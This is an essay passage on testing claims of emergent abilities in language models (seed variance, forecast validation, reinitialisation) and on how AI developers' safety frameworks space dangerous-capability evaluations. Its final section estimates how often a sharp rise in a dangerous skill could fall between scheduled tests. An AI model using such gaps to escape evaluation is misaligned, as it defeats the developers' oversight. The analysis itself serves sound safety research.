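One run per size can't show that the scores at any one size form two clusters. If the scores switch between floor and ceiling as size grows, the cause could be luck, or the training recipe could suit some sizes and not others. For instance, a model with 40 attention heads might always learn the task, while one with 41 always fails. The regression assumes that success changes smoothly with size, so it would treat both cases the same way.

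A mixed design gets most of the benefit of both training many sizes and repeating runs. Researchers can train one seed at many sizes, find the region where successes and failures alternate, and train more seeds at a size in the middle of it. If the success probability there is near one half, six runs at that size have a 97% chance of including both outcomes. They need more runs only to measure the probability or to separate overlapping clusters.

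### Unpredictability takes a forecast

To show that a rise was unpredictable, someone has to record a forecast from the smaller models, including which measurements it uses, and compare it with the larger model's score. Wei describes one possible test, which uses small models' accuracy and cross-entropy loss to predict a large model's loss, then converts that loss into exact-match accuracy. A failed extrapolation of accuracy alone would not test that method.

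The model sizes must also be close enough together to test the claim. Testing Wei's statement that some behaviours can't be predicted "even with 2x less compute" requires a model with half the compute of the one that shows the ability. PaLM's sizes are about eight times apart, so they can't be used for this test. Results from a family like that can show at most that a forecast fails across an eightfold gap.

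The way Lourie and colleagues divided their models would suit a test of emergence. They estimated scaling laws on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used those with 67 and 134 million for validation, and kept those with 268 million for the final test. Validation sizes let researchers choose between formulas without looking at the score they are trying to predict. Without them, a researcher can try several formulas and choose which to report based on whether it predicts that score.

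Their results also show that poorly trained small models can cause bad forecasts. In predictions of loss, tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and amount of data halved the mean squared error at the test size. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the error by 98%. Before claiming that a rise can't be predicted, researchers should therefore show that the same small models can predict something easier, such as the large model's loss.

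If runs fall into two clusters, forecasting a single score makes little sense. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating to large scales means predicting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. A forecast might give a 70% chance of a score near 85% and a 30% chance of a score near zero. A score of 2% on the next run would be no reason to reject that forecast, so a developer who trains one large model can't test the forecast on one task.

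Many tasks together provide a better test. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for each of 20 tasks. About 16 scores should fall inside their intervals, and if the tasks were independent, 12 or fewer would do so only 3% of the time. But when all the scores come from one model, an unstable training run could lower every score, so 12 out of 20 would be weaker evidence against the forecasts than the 3% figure suggests.

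### When nobody can repeat the largest run

One objection to these requirements is that developers can't train a frontier model 29 times. Twenty-nine runs of the largest GPT-3 model would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

But the claim that an ability is absent is about the models below the jump, so those are the ones that need repeated runs. Twenty-nine runs with 13 billion parameters would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or slightly more than two runs of the largest GPT-3 model. That is still expensive, and repeated runs would be even more expensive for a newer family whose second-largest model is itself near the frontier. Researchers who can't afford the runs should claim only that one model of a given size lacked the ability and one larger model had it.

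The substitutes that need less compute each give part of the answer. Partial reinitialisation, which resets a few layers of a trained model, makes dozens of runs feasible. Zhao and colleagues justify it by arguing that abilities compete for space in a small network, so chance can decide which ones it learns. The method can show that runs can split into successes and failures, but the share of successes depends on the mixture of training text, so it can't estimate how often ordinary pretraining would succeed.

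Resetting progressively more layers could improve the method. If the runs split into the same proportions whether researchers reset one layer, a quarter of the network or half of it, full retraining would probably give a similar result. If the proportions kept changing, the results for one layer would be weak evidence about a new model.

Small models trained from scratch avoid the problem of inherited knowledge. According to Lourie and colleagues, a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so the 299 runs needed to find a 1% cluster would take less than 300 processor-hours. Finding good settings first could take another 256 runs. Small models are the best way to study how success depends on size and seed in general, but only for tasks they can learn. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from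 small models to large ones.

The assumption that equal loss means equal capabilities is safer for broad benchmarks than for an emergence claim about one skill. If it held exactly for every skill, two training runs with different seeds but equal loss could never differ in whether they had learned a task, and the repeated Pythia runs make that doubtful.

Pooling many public models is the best way to test forecasts without training new models. But these models differ in much more than size, so the pool can't show that models of a given size lack an ability. With only one run of each model, researchers also can't separate luck from differences in training recipe.

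I would rank small models first for studying chance and pooled models first for prediction. I would use partial reinitialisation to check whether effects found in small models can occur in larger ones.

### Evaluation intervals in safety frameworks

The spacing between tested models also matters to AI developers, who have to decide how often to test new models for dangerous abilities. Several once set the interval by effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation. A method that improves performance as much as doubling the compute counts as a doubling.

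OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including during training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

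These intervals work like a scale grid, so the same arithmetic shows what they could miss. The last column uses a rise that takes place over a factor of about three in compute, which is roughly the width implied by GPT-3's two-digit addition scores.

| Developer | Former interval | Widths that could fall between two tests | Chance of missing a half-decade rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | Under 0.30 decades | 0% |
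| Anthropic | 4 times | Under 0.60 decades | 17% |
| Google | 6 times | Under 0.78 decades | 36% |

A developer who missed a rise would still discover the ability at the next test, but would have had no intermediate score as a warning. The calculation also treats effective compute as raw compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through a weighted combination of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question. A measure like this could rise smoothly while one dangerous skill jumped.

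To create a safety buffer, Google wanted early-warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase of a critical ability. If such a test exists, at least one scheduled evaluation falls between the model passing it and reaching the critical ability, however steeply that ability rises. It is difficult to find an easier task that reliably improves first. Low scores on the dangerous task itself can serve as the warning only if those scores rise gradually enough.

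Anthropic's 2025 policy also included a provision similar to gap-splitting. If a model was just below a capability threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Such a limit makes the training steps smaller where a rise in ability is most likely to matter.

The developers have since moved away from fixed compute intervals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tied testing to deployments and, where forecasts justified it, to selected checkpoints during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, and another for later versions if their abilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier safety case. Google can test more often if fast progress makes the buffer look too small.

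Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internally deployed one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Its change log explains why Anthropic had earlier relaxed some of its strict rules. Testing every three months had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science couldn't support a precise figure.

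A calendar interval covers more compute when progress speeds up. The 2026 policy illustrates baseline progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 to 3 in three to six months, which is within the old fourfold limit. If progress doubled in the policy's sense, to 81-fold per year, it would grow by a factor of 3 to 9 in the same period. A six-month interval could then miss a rise that spans almost a tenfold increase in effective compute, unless the rules for significantly more capable models triggered an earlier analysis.

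Seed variance affects these tests differently from research claims. A developer testing a model it intends to release needs to know what that model can do, whether or not another seed would have given the same result. Seed variance matters when the developer uses the result to predict the next model. If the current model lacks a dangerous ability only because of its seed, a new run of the same size could have it without the increase in compute that would trigger a new test.
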